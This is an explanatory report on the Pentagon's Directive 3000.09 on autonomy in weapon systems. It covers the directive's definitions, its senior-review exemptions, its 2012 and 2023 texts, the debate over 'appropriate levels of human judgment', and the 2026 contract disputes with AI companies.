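# Defense One's reporting on DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons

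## Defense One, the directive and its main definitions

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems," is the United States military's policy on weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action. Such a weapon is usually called a lethal autonomous weapon when it uses lethal force, and critics often call it a "killer robot." The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and released a revised version in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It also requires some autonomous weapons to pass a review by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. It does not prohibit autonomous weapons, although military officers have at times said it does.

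Defense One, a trade publication on US defense, has reported on that confusion. It started in 2013, the year after the first version of the directive, and belongs to the media company GovExec. Defense One's science and technology editor, Patrick Tucker, covers military technology. GovExec's *Ten Years of Defense One* (2023) put the site's traffic at well over a million page views a month, largely from leaders in defense and national security, though the same page also offers sponsorships for sale. The site runs both news and opinion. Defense One's *When May a Robot Kill?*, from January 2023, is a news report on the revised directive that quotes a Pentagon official and an outside analyst. For opinion pieces, Defense One's *Writers' Guidelines* ask outside contributors for a fresh argument that leads to recommendations for defense leaders. Claims about the directive in those pieces are therefore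 their authors' own, and some of the authors have been senior officials with a stake in the policy.

### What a directive is

A directive is an internal policy document that the secretary or deputy secretary of defense signs. The Department of Defense's *Frequently Asked Questions About DoD Issuances*, written for the staff who draft such documents, explains that they are more than guidance because they bind every part of the department to which they apply. An office that wants an exception must raise it with the office responsible for the document. Pentagon lawyers must confirm that a directive does not contradict US law before anyone signs it.

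Because a directive is not a statute, Congress does not vote on it, and a later secretary or deputy secretary can rewrite or cancel it through the department's own procedure. *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), issued under the Defense Department's secondary title, the Department of War, sets the current rules for that procedure. It allots 160 working days to a new or reissued directive and 98 to a substantive change, excluding drafting time, and allows faster schedules.

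Under the same rules, the department should update or cancel a directive within ten years of publication. A directive that passes the ten-year mark stays in force until someone acts, although administrators may propose removing it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) originally had a stricter condition. It would expire on November 21, 2022, unless the department reissued, cancelled or recertified it within five years. The May 2017 version no longer included that clause. If the department had neither deleted the clause nor recertified the directive, the policy would have expired about two months before its replacement was issued.

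The directive applies only within the Defense Department, which includes the military services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the defense agencies and the department's other organizations. It does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, the Department of Homeland Security or any other civilian agency, because they are outside the department. It could therefore cover an armed drone operated by the Air Force but not the same drone operated by the CIA. The Pentagon's rules require it to publish any directions to the public or other agencies in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules, and Directive 3000.09 is only an internal issuance.

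### Where the 2012 text came from

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted the original directive, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed on November 21, 2012. Scharre is now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which published *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), his line-by-line commentary on the later revision.

The directive's stated purpose was to set policy and assign responsibilities for autonomous functions in weapons, and to establish guidelines to reduce the likelihood and harm of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements." The glossary defines both failures and unintended engagements broadly. A failure may come from human error, a software bug, jamming, decoys, an enemy cyberattack or an unforeseen battlefield situation. An unintended engagement is a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not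 mean to target, and it includes unacceptable collateral damage.

This frames the problem as a safety engineer would, as one of weapons hitting the wrong target. A weapon that works as designed and kills the person its commander meant it to kill has not failed in this sense, whatever one thinks of leaving the choice to a machine. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) says more openly that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and that it does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing.

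The Pentagon was also hearing calls for more autonomy at the time. The week after the directive was signed, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had urged it that summer to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions."

Two days before Carter signed the directive, Human Rights Watch called for a preemptive ban on the development and use of fully autonomous weapons. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, pointed out the coincidence that month on the academic blog Duck of Minerva. She wrote that the policy looked designed to weaken the main argument for a ban, which is that robots cannot tell soldiers from civilians or weigh civilian harm against military gain, but she doubted that this was its purpose.

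The directive's substance must have been in place before Human Rights Watch published its report. Many offices comment on a directive, and it then gets a final legal review, for which the Department of Defense guidance to drafters allows 25 working days. Officials could still have timed the signature with the campaign in mind, but neither the dates nor the directive itself shows whether they did.

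### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ..." Engaging a target means attacking it. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, fits this definition. Its crew launches it toward an area, where it circles and dives into an enemy radar if it detects one. The crew decides that radars in that area are worth attacking, but nobody picks the particular radar.

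A semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The American AMRAAM air-to-air missile is an example. After a pilot chooses an enemy aircraft and fires, the missile flies toward the aircraft's predicted position, then switches on its own radar and homes in. No one steers it during this last stretch, and the pilot may already have turned away. It still counts as semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the target.

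The third term, operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, covers a subset of autonomous weapons. These weapons select and engage targets by themselves, but their operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur." Scharre gives the example of Aegis, the combat system on US Navy ships. In its most automatic mode, Aegis fires at incoming missiles unless the crew supervising it intervenes. Such systems exist because a volley of missiles may arrive faster than people can approve each shot.

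The 2012 text called this third class "human-supervised" and used the term "human operator" throughout. The 2023 text drops the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

In her 2012 post, Carpenter correctly noted that supervision is optional under the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, which includes systems that nobody can call off. She also argued that the Pentagon graded autonomy by people's power to intervene, whereas Human Rights Watch graded it by their power to select targets. This seems only half right. The directive uses intervention to distinguish supervised autonomous weapons from unsupervised ones, but it uses target selection, as Human Rights Watch does, to distinguish semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones.

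### Why the sophistication of the machine does not matter

As long as an operator keeps control over the decision to select targets, the glossary allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, prioritize selected targets, decide when to fire and guide itself to impact. Neither definition mentions artificial intelligence. A drone with the best image recognition available is semi-autonomous if a person picks each vehicle it strikes, while the Harpy, which needs little more than a sensor for radar emissions, is autonomous.

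Selecting a target is harder to define. An operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, and until 2023 the directive did not define how broad such a group could be. If "enemy tanks" were a group, then a missile sent to hunt for any tank in a valley would be semi-autonomous, and hardly any weapon would be autonomous. The 2023 text closes this gap by counting a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a particular model of tank, as a specific target group. An operator who sends a missile against six tanks on a certain road has therefore selected the targets, but if the operator sends it to look for any tank of a certain model, the missile selects them. Scharre calls this the most significant clarification in the revision because it directly affects which weapons count as autonomous.

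The word "intended" in the semi-autonomous definition also matters. A homing missile that switches on its seeker in flight will attack what the seeker finds, which may be the wrong aircraft. The directive classes such missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics and procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. A weapon's class therefore depends partly on how people use it. It can also depend on a setting, because Aegis and the Army's Patriot air defense system both have modes with different degrees of autonomy.

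A change in the definition of target selection leaves a difficulty that Scharre's notes do not address. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), as amended in 2017, defined target selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged. The 2023 text defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement. A determination is a decision, but identification is a routine software task, and the directive elsewhere lets semi-autonomous weapons identify "potential targets." Suppose a program proposes one vehicle and an operator presses a button two seconds later. On the most natural reading, the operator has selected the target and the weapon is semi-autonomous, since the glossary still refers to the operator's control over the decision. But the definitions set no minimum for how long the operator must look or how much the operator must know.

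### What falls outside the directive

The directive covers weapons from design to use and applies to both lethal and non-lethal force. Defense One's description of the 2012 text as a "doctrine on lethal autonomous weapons" is therefore imprecise. The glossary does not define "lethal autonomous weapon", and a system that only jams enemy electronics can meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

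The 2023 text excludes the following altogether:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone without weapons
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example by laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

Some of these exclusions are easy to understand. An unguided shell doesn't select a target, and a person steers a wire-guided missile. The exclusion of mines is odder, because a mine goes off when something triggers it, with no operator involved, which is close to the plain meaning of an autonomous weapon. The directive excluded mines in 2012 and again in 2023 without giving a reason. The cyber exclusion is also wide, so the policy would not cover a program that chose and attacked enemy computer networks by itself.

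The last item was added in 2023. It probably doesn't cover software that sifts surveillance data and proposes targets to a headquarters, though such software can affect who is killed as much as a missile's seeker does. The software would probably be covered if it were part of a weapon system, a term the directive refers readers to the department's dictionary to define.

The directive excludes mines entirely. Weapons that it only exempts from the senior review, such as purely semi-autonomous missiles, must still meet its rules on design, testing and human judgment.

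### Dates

- **November 21, 2012:** Carter signs the original directive.
- **May 8, 2017:** The Pentagon publishes Change 1, which it describes as an administrative update of titles and references. The expiry clause is gone from this version.
- **January 25, 2023:** The revised directive takes effect with the approval of Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, and replaces the 2012 text.
- **June 5, 2026:** A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, orders an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

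## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means and why it is mistaken for a ban

Defense One opened its January 2023 report on the revised directive by correcting the belief that the Pentagon has "a hard rule against using lethal autonomous weapons." Even under the 2012 text, it reported, the military could build such weapons if they passed a senior review. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the site that the Pentagon wants "a high bar both procedurally and technically" for these weapons, "but not a ban." Defense One also cited Gen. John Murray, who led Army Futures Command in 2021, as an officer who had misunderstood the policy.

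The main claim is right, but some of the evidence for it is weak. Allen was answering a different question in the printed quotation, and Murray had not said that autonomous weapons were forbidden.

### What Allen was denying

Just after mentioning the popular belief in "some kind of a ban," Defense One quoted Allen as writing that "no such requirement appears" in the directive or in any other Pentagon policy. The requirement Allen meant was human approval of an attack. The quote comes from his 2022 CSIS paper, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, where he called Col. Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's joint office for countering small drones, "simply wrong." Pelini had told reporters in February 2021 that department policy required a human to be in the decision cycle at some point "to authorize the engagement."

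Defense One's conclusion holds, because a few lines later Allen says that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop." Defense One should have quoted that sentence instead. The slip matters because someone who learns from the article that no ban exists could still believe that a soldier must approve every shot.

### What the text requires

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise judgment. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each engagement, though people who discuss it often confuse the three.

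A ban would make the review procedure pointless. In the Department of Defense flow chart in the 2023 text, a weapon program that goes to senior review proceeds if the reviewers approve it. Otherwise, the department may not develop or field the weapon.

The directive sets up a process for approving autonomous weapons, which by definition pick their own targets. Requiring a human to approve each engagement would outlaw the feature that makes them autonomous. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the omission was intentional. He notes that the department does use the phrase for nuclear weapons. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promises to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the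 president's decisions on using them.

The directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," is a rule about design. A weapon meets it if people can exercise judgment when they use it. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorize, direct or operate the weapon to take "appropriate care" and to obey the law of war and their rules of engagement.

The standard also applies to the use of force as a whole, not just the choice of each target. Before formal development, reviewers must verify that the design allows for judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon." Before fielding, they look at training, doctrine and the operator's interface. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for Congress, likewise says the standard requires a person to assess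 the situation and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which may then operate autonomously.

A rule requiring human approval can still come from outside the directive. The Pentagon's news item on Pelini's briefing, preserved as ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021), attributed the requirement to rules of engagement, the orders governing when forces may fire. Counter-drone units may well have had such orders in 2021. But Pelini cited department policy, and Allen was right to correct him on that.

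### A missile that nobody can recall

Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that uses image recognition to find its target in airspace where communications don't work. Human decisions start long before the flight. Engineers decide what the software should recognize, and testers try it under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. Under the directive, those tests must give sufficient confidence that the missile will attack only within the time and area its commander intends. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must break off or ask an operator for more input, which it can't do without communications.

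A commander then authorizes force in that area with that weapon, and a pilot decides to launch. The missile flies out, switches on its seeker and heads for the first thing its software identifies as a target, and nobody can stop it. In Horowitz's view, the commander and the pilot have both exercised human judgment, just as they would with today's AMRAAM, and the only difference is that "the seeker used to identify the target is now smarter."

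That understates the change. A pilot who fires an AMRAAM has normally chosen a particular aircraft. With the new missile, the pilot may have judged only that whatever the software recognizes in that airspace will be a lawful target. Over open sea in a declared war zone, that judgment may be almost as good as choosing the aircraft, but near an airliner's route it would be much worse. The standard leaves the reviewers and the commander to tell these situations apart.

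### How the misreadings spread

Murray made his remark in April 2021 at a conference on the law of future war. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* (2021) reports that he said a person had to be part of the decision when it involved "a lethal effect against another human." He thought this was "well within our current policies." The article itself then called it "official Defense Department policy," a claim Allen rejected.

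Murray clearly did not think the Pentagon had banned autonomous weapons, although Defense One introduced him as an example of leaders who "insist that they are strictly prohibited" from building lethal ones. In the same talk, he asked whether anyone could make a hundred separate decisions against a swarm of drones, and whether a human in the loop was "even necessary" against an unmanned target. He also pointed out that the Patriot and C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, could already fire automatically. His words about drawing a line sound more like a commander's own rule, which the policy allows, than a description of what the policy requires.

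Outside the Pentagon, the idea of a prohibition came largely from Human Rights Watch, which was calling for a ban. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes the directive as "in effect a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons," with possible waivers. The 2012 text listed the kinds of weapons that could proceed without senior review. The only autonomous weapons on the list that could operate without human supervision were those that used non-lethal force against objects. Any weapon meant for use "outside the policies" on the list needed high-level approval.

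Human Rights Watch read the list as a limit on what the Pentagon could build, and the approval as a waiver of it. It took the directive's ten-year life to be the length of a moratorium. Like Pelini, it also mistakenly said the directive had a "basic requirement" that a human be "in the loop" for lethal force.

Others repeated the claim. Stop Killer Robots' *New US policy* relayed the phrase "world's first moratorium" to supporters of the campaign for a ban. *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a memorandum from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic for delegates to treaty talks, still described the United States as "generally prohibiting their use" for five to ten years.

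Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, corrects this reading in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023). She points out that the ten-year limit is a normal feature of Pentagon directives. But she goes too far when she writes that the policy placed no restrictions on development or use, because a weapon that reviewers reject cannot go ahead.

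On either reading, a lethal autonomous weapon outside the listed categories needed approval from senior officials. Human Rights Watch treated that approval as an exception to a prohibition, while Kahn treats it as an extra step in a permitted program. The difference might matter to a program manager deciding whether to propose such a weapon. By 2023 Human Rights Watch no longer spoke of a moratorium, and its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) objects instead that the directive does not absolutely prohibit any autonomous weapon.

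Kahn reports that some department leaders saw the review as a bureaucratic obstacle. Horowitz writes that many people in the department thought autonomous weapons were prohibited, while advocacy groups outside "seemed to think" the Pentagon was "stockpiling killer robots in the basement." The evidence for the belief in a ban is much stronger. Horowitz names no group that believed in a secret arsenal, and Human Rights Watch wrote in 2013 that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist."

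Horowitz also rejects the idea that the directive restricts research, experiments and prototypes. He argues that these myths slow the military down because developers fear obstacles that don't exist. He was in a good position to hear what Pentagon staff believed, though he is also defending a policy his own office wrote. Allen gives the example of Pelini, a colonel whose job was to develop defenses against drones. Pelini thought the policy forbade a use of autonomy that it exempts even from the senior review.

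The word "loop" probably keeps the confusion going because, as Horowitz explains, it can refer to a whole operation or a single shot. A general who promises that a human will always be in the loop may mean that somebody always authorizes the mission, while the audience imagines somebody approving each target.

### The objection that "appropriate" has no definition

The directive's glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "human judgment." In 2013 Human Rights Watch asked whether one operator overseeing a dozen supervised weapons would meet the standard. Ten years later, the group complained that the revision still did not make clear what level was appropriate or who would decide. The directive doesn't specify the level, but it partly specifies who decides. Three senior officials check for human judgment in any weapon that needs their review, and the military services are responsible for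 designing it into the rest.

Supporters of these weapons make the same complaint. In *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), a US Army War College monograph, Brennan Deveraux wants the military to prepare to use them. He finds the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times in the directive but still cannot tell from it what a commander must do before launching such a weapon. He notes that the instruction to take appropriate care and follow the law of war "could be applied to any weapon."

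The usual reply is that the right level depends on the weapon and the setting, and Horowitz's other examples show why. The Phalanx, a gun that defends Navy ships, normally has a person in direct control, but its operator can switch it to automatic when more missiles arrive than a person could handle. Few objects near a warship under missile attack could be mistaken for a missile. A drone sent by a commander to shoot down enemy bombers might also need little supervision, if tests had shown that its software could recognize them. An autonomous tank would encounter far more varied targets and situations, so Horowitz expects it to need much more human oversight and narrower missions. His rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to justify autonomy.

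This is a good argument against setting one fixed level for every weapon, but not for publishing no levels at all. Deveraux's own proposals vary with the weapon and the theater. He would let a division or joint task force release the most controversial weapons, those that operate deep in enemy territory, and leave less controversial ones to a brigade or even a battalion. Staffs would use a checklist covering engagement areas and how long a weapon may run without human contact. The Army already varies release authority in this way for long-range missiles and scatterable mines.

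Deveraux also quotes Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who thinks the standard is met if the weapon's use is part of a sequence tied to "a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack." That is at least a definition, but it's a lenient one, because almost any launch that a commander had ordered against a lawful target would satisfy it.

Critics of the standard often prefer "meaningful human control," a phrase from the international talks on autonomous weapons. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), an article in a Georgetown law journal, Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli argues that the Pentagon should adopt it. He agrees with Horowitz that talk of loops is useless, because a person who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on is in the loop but contributes nothing. He considers control generally meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape" what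 the system does, and he would apply this definition to software that proposes targets as well as to weapons.

The United States has repeatedly rejected the phrase "meaningful human control." Horowitz says it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons get. The 2023 revision of the directive also deleted several uses of the word "control." At a briefing attended by Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon official said the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. DiNapoli thinks American officials sometimes interpret "control" too narrowly, as manual control.

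Definitions of meaningful human control differ on whether a person must be able to intervene after launch. DiNapoli compares four organizations' definitions, and three require some ability to intervene. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, for example, asks for a means to abort an attack rapidly. The missile that nobody can recall would not meet that requirement. The exception is a 2015 definition from the Center for a New American Security, which Horowitz wrote with Scharre. It requires informed decisions, enough information to judge that an attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. The missile could satisfy that definition, and probably DiNapoli's too. Adopting the phrase "meaningful human control" would therefore change little unless the Pentagon also accepted a duty to keep the ability to intervene.

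### Anthropic, OpenAI and "all lawful purposes"

In early 2026 the meaning of the directive became part of a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes," but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense but said current AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 4, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

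The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so using one that has passed the required reviews can count among the "lawful purposes." Anthropic was therefore asking for a stricter limit on these weapons than the policy contains.

According to Security Management's *Anthropic Refusal*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. This public assurance may rule out very little, because a commander's decision to launch counts as human involvement under the directive's standard.

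Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's terms as a clear sign that it is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That infers a lot from a contract dispute, since a department can refuse a supplier's limits and still keep its own. The Congressional Research Service notes that no public evidence shows the Pentagon was using Claude or any similar model in autonomous weapons.

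Horowitz thinks Anthropic was right about the technology but chose a bad term. In a March 2026 interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he said that nobody knows what the company means by "fully autonomous weapons." The directive does not use the term. The Congressional Research Service treats weapons as fully autonomous if they need no further human input, while Human Rights Watch has also applied the term to weapons with only token supervision.

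In the same interview, Horowitz credited the law of war and the Pentagon's separate rules on the use of force with keeping humans involved in battlefield decisions. He said that what keeps them involved "has nothing to do with" the directive, which governs how the department develops and fields weapons. This fits his earlier argument that the directive requires no human in the loop, but it also means the judgment standard by itself does less to keep humans involved than its prominence suggests.

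OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. It announced that the department had accepted a red line against using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* (2026) finds it unclear why the Pentagon would accept this limit from OpenAI but not from Anthropic, unless the two sides read the terms differently.

According to the contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the Pentagon may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." Directive 3000.09 requires room for human judgment but does not generally require human control over engagements. The clause therefore applies only where another rule requires such control, which makes it much narrower than the red line OpenAI announced. The contract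 does cite the directive, but for its requirement that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems undergo rigorous verification, validation and testing.

A technical restriction probably limits the Pentagon more. OpenAI says it supplies its models only through the cloud and does not put them on "edge devices," meaning hardware in the field such as a drone's own computer. Horowitz considers the distinction sensible, because an autonomous weapon generally has to work without a data link and so cannot depend on a cloud model. The Pentagon could still use a cloud model to plan operations.

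## The senior review, its exemptions and the January 2023 revision

Under the 2023 text, an autonomous weapon system needs the approval of senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless it fits one of four exemptions or receives a waiver. War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, calls these approvals "two extra rounds of review" because they are in addition to the checks every weapon goes through.

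### When the reviews happen and who approves

The Department of Defense glossary places the start of formal development for a major program at Milestone B, the decision to begin engineering a weapon for production. Smaller programs start formal development after the preliminary design review that ends their work on maturing the technology.

Earlier research and experiments need no senior review. Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not, does not, cover S&T" (science and technology), according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023). His statement is slightly too broad, because the directive applies to the design and testing of autonomous weapons, so its design rules could cover a prototype. But a laboratory can build such a weapon and fire it on a test range before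 any of the senior officials approves it.

Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, as opposed to "testing, exercises, or experiments." The definition explicitly includes prototypes, so a service can't avoid the second review by giving a combat unit a weapon and calling it a prototype. The 2012 text defined neither fielding nor formal development.

Three officials must all approve a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US officer. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering.

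### What the officials must verify

Before formal development, the officials mostly examine a design and a set of plans. The design must allow for human judgment in the weapon's expected use. It must also keep engagements within the time and area the commander intends, account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and minimize failures. The program needs a preliminary legal review and a plan for testing reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. A weapon that uses AI also needs a plan for following the department's AI ethics principles.

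The second review requires completed work rather than plans. The program must have demonstrated that the weapon's controls, doctrine and training let people exercise judgment and obey the law of war. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Tests must have assessed reliability under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. The program must also have a way to monitor for changes in data, surroundings or use that could cause failures. Lawyers must have completed a full legal review in coordination with the department's general counsel.

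The directive sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements. Before development, the planned testing must meet "a sufficient standard" given the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. A weapon meant for a crowded road should therefore need stronger evidence than one meant for open sea. The under secretary for research oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability." Scharre expects these to help answer how safe a weapon must be.

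The Department of Defense's press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, listed as a requirement that a weapon "has demonstrated appropriate performance," whereas the directive's clause on the second review requires only that tests "assess" performance. Another paragraph of the directive requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons work as expected, but the officials still have to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

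### The four exemptions

The following weapons do not need the senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or non-lethal, with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel targets in local defense, to intercept attempted "time-critical or saturation attacks." They may defend fixed installations with personnel, or platforms such as ships with personnel on board. The weapon may be on a network instead of at the place it defends.
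3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel targets to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels on operational deployment.
4. Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, to materiel targets in accordance with the department's directive on non-lethal weapons.

A saturation attack sends more missiles or aircraft than a defender can handle one by one. "Materiel" is the military's word for equipment, so the second and third exemptions don't cover weapons that select people as targets. They can still cover weapons that kill people, because an air defense battery that shoots down a crewed aircraft has engaged materiel even if the pilot dies.

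Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "defending" does "a ton of work" in the third exemption. He imagined a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon that wanders near enemy tanks and fights them without prior senior review. The exemption would still require an operator who could stop the robot, but the text doesn't define "defending," so his worry has a basis. Scharre also notes that the third exemption lacks the limit to time-critical or saturation attacks. A drone deep in enemy territory could be under threat for its entire mission.

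Exempt weapons go through the ordinary approval process. The 2023 text also requires the under secretary for acquisition to make programs document why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre likens this to adding a box to check, because the acquisition process had not previously required programs to determine whether their weapons needed the review.

### The waiver

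Only the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review, and only for "urgent military need," which the directive does not define. Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may request a waiver. The waiver can remove both the approvals and the list of things the officials would have verified, and the clause sets no time limit.

A waiver removes the check by senior officials that a service has met the directive's other requirements, but those requirements still apply. The weapon must allow appropriate levels of human judgment and undergo realistic testing, and the service must train its operators. The service must also conduct a legal review, which a separate paragraph requires for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

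The 2012 text protected the legal review more plainly. It allowed a waiver "with the exception of the requirement for a legal review." The 2023 clause drops those words, a change Scharre does not mention. The drafters may have thought them unnecessary, given the separate paragraph. But the general counsel's specific duty to coordinate on a weapon's legal review applies to weapons submitted for senior review, so a waiver could leave more of the work to the service's own lawyers.

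### Four invented weapons on the decision chart

The 2023 text includes a flow chart with four yes-or-no questions about exemptions and earlier approvals. A yes to any of them lets a program proceed under the ordinary acquisition rules, and a no to all four sends it to senior review.

A destroyer might carry a gun that selects and fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches, ready to stop it. The gun is autonomous, but it needs no senior review because it defends a crewed ship against a fast attack and its targets are objects. The exemption would no longer apply if the Navy wanted the gun to select swimmers as targets.

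A missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous, so it is exempt from the review. It would lose that exemption if engineers added a mode that let it find its own targets, even if pilots seldom used that mode.

A munition that circles over a wide area looking for a certain model of rocket launcher, with nobody able to call it off, would need both senior reviews. It qualifies for none of the exemptions because it is unsupervised and explosive, and because the operator has chosen only an area and a type of vehicle, which does not count as selecting a target. The officials would have to consider what the munition does when it finds a civilian truck with the same chassis.

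The fourth weapon is an armed drone that entered service as a semi-autonomous weapon, without senior review. Its remote crew has always chosen its targets, but a software update now lets the drone choose them itself. Under the 2023 text, the updated drone is a modification of a non-autonomous weapon and needs the review just as a new weapon would. An exemption might apply if the software could fire only at objects threatening the drone and an operator could intervene. Otherwise, commanders in the field may not use the new mode until the officials have approved it. The timing of the first review is less clear, because a software update may never have the preliminary design review that marks the start of formal development.

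An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The directive does not define how much difference is substantial, and it also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. A unit could use that ability as intended by retraining its drones every week to recognize new decoys, but after enough small changes the drones might no longer match what the officials had approved. Outsiders cannot see how much change the Pentagon allows before it requires a new review. In September 2023 a spokesperson declined to discuss the review process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

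### The 2012 and 2023 texts compared

| Point | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Central standard | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Same words |
| Approval before formal development | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
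| Approval before fielding | Same three officials | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Supervised defense of crewed platforms and bases | Exempt, except against people | Exempt against equipment; now includes networked weapons located elsewhere |
| Supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles | No exemption | Exempt against equipment |
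| Changes to an approved weapon | More testing, but no rule on when to repeat the review | New review after substantial changes |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Request for a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four officials |
| Working group | None | Advises programs and supports the reviewers |
| AI ethical principles | None (the department adopted them in 2020) | Weapons that use AI must follow them |

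The list of officials changed mostly because the Pentagon split its office for acquisition, technology and logistics in two in 2018, and the revision divides that office's role between its successors. The revision separately replaces the chairman with the vice chairman. Scharre at one point lists the vice chairman as a 2012 approver, but the 2012 text names the chairman, as Scharre correctly writes in his note on the waiver clause.

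Some of the rewording affects only how the list reads. The 2012 text said that certain weapons "may be used" for certain purposes, which looked like a list of permissions and encouraged the belief that the directive banned autonomous weapons. The 2023 text introduces the list as weapons that "do not require the senior review." Scharre comments that any weapon with an autonomous mode now needs the review. That is true only if no other exemption applies. The second exemption covers Aegis and Patriot when they operate under supervision to defend crewed ships or bases against missiles.

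The additions for networked weapons and uncrewed vehicles loosen the policy. Scharre explains that the old rule kept people close enough to a supervised weapon to shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Breaking Defense warns that a distant weapon could still fire after its network failed, and notes that Patriot launchers fired in error in 2003. The 2023 text requires a supervised weapon to be designed so that operators can intervene, but doesn't specify what the weapon should do if they lose contact.

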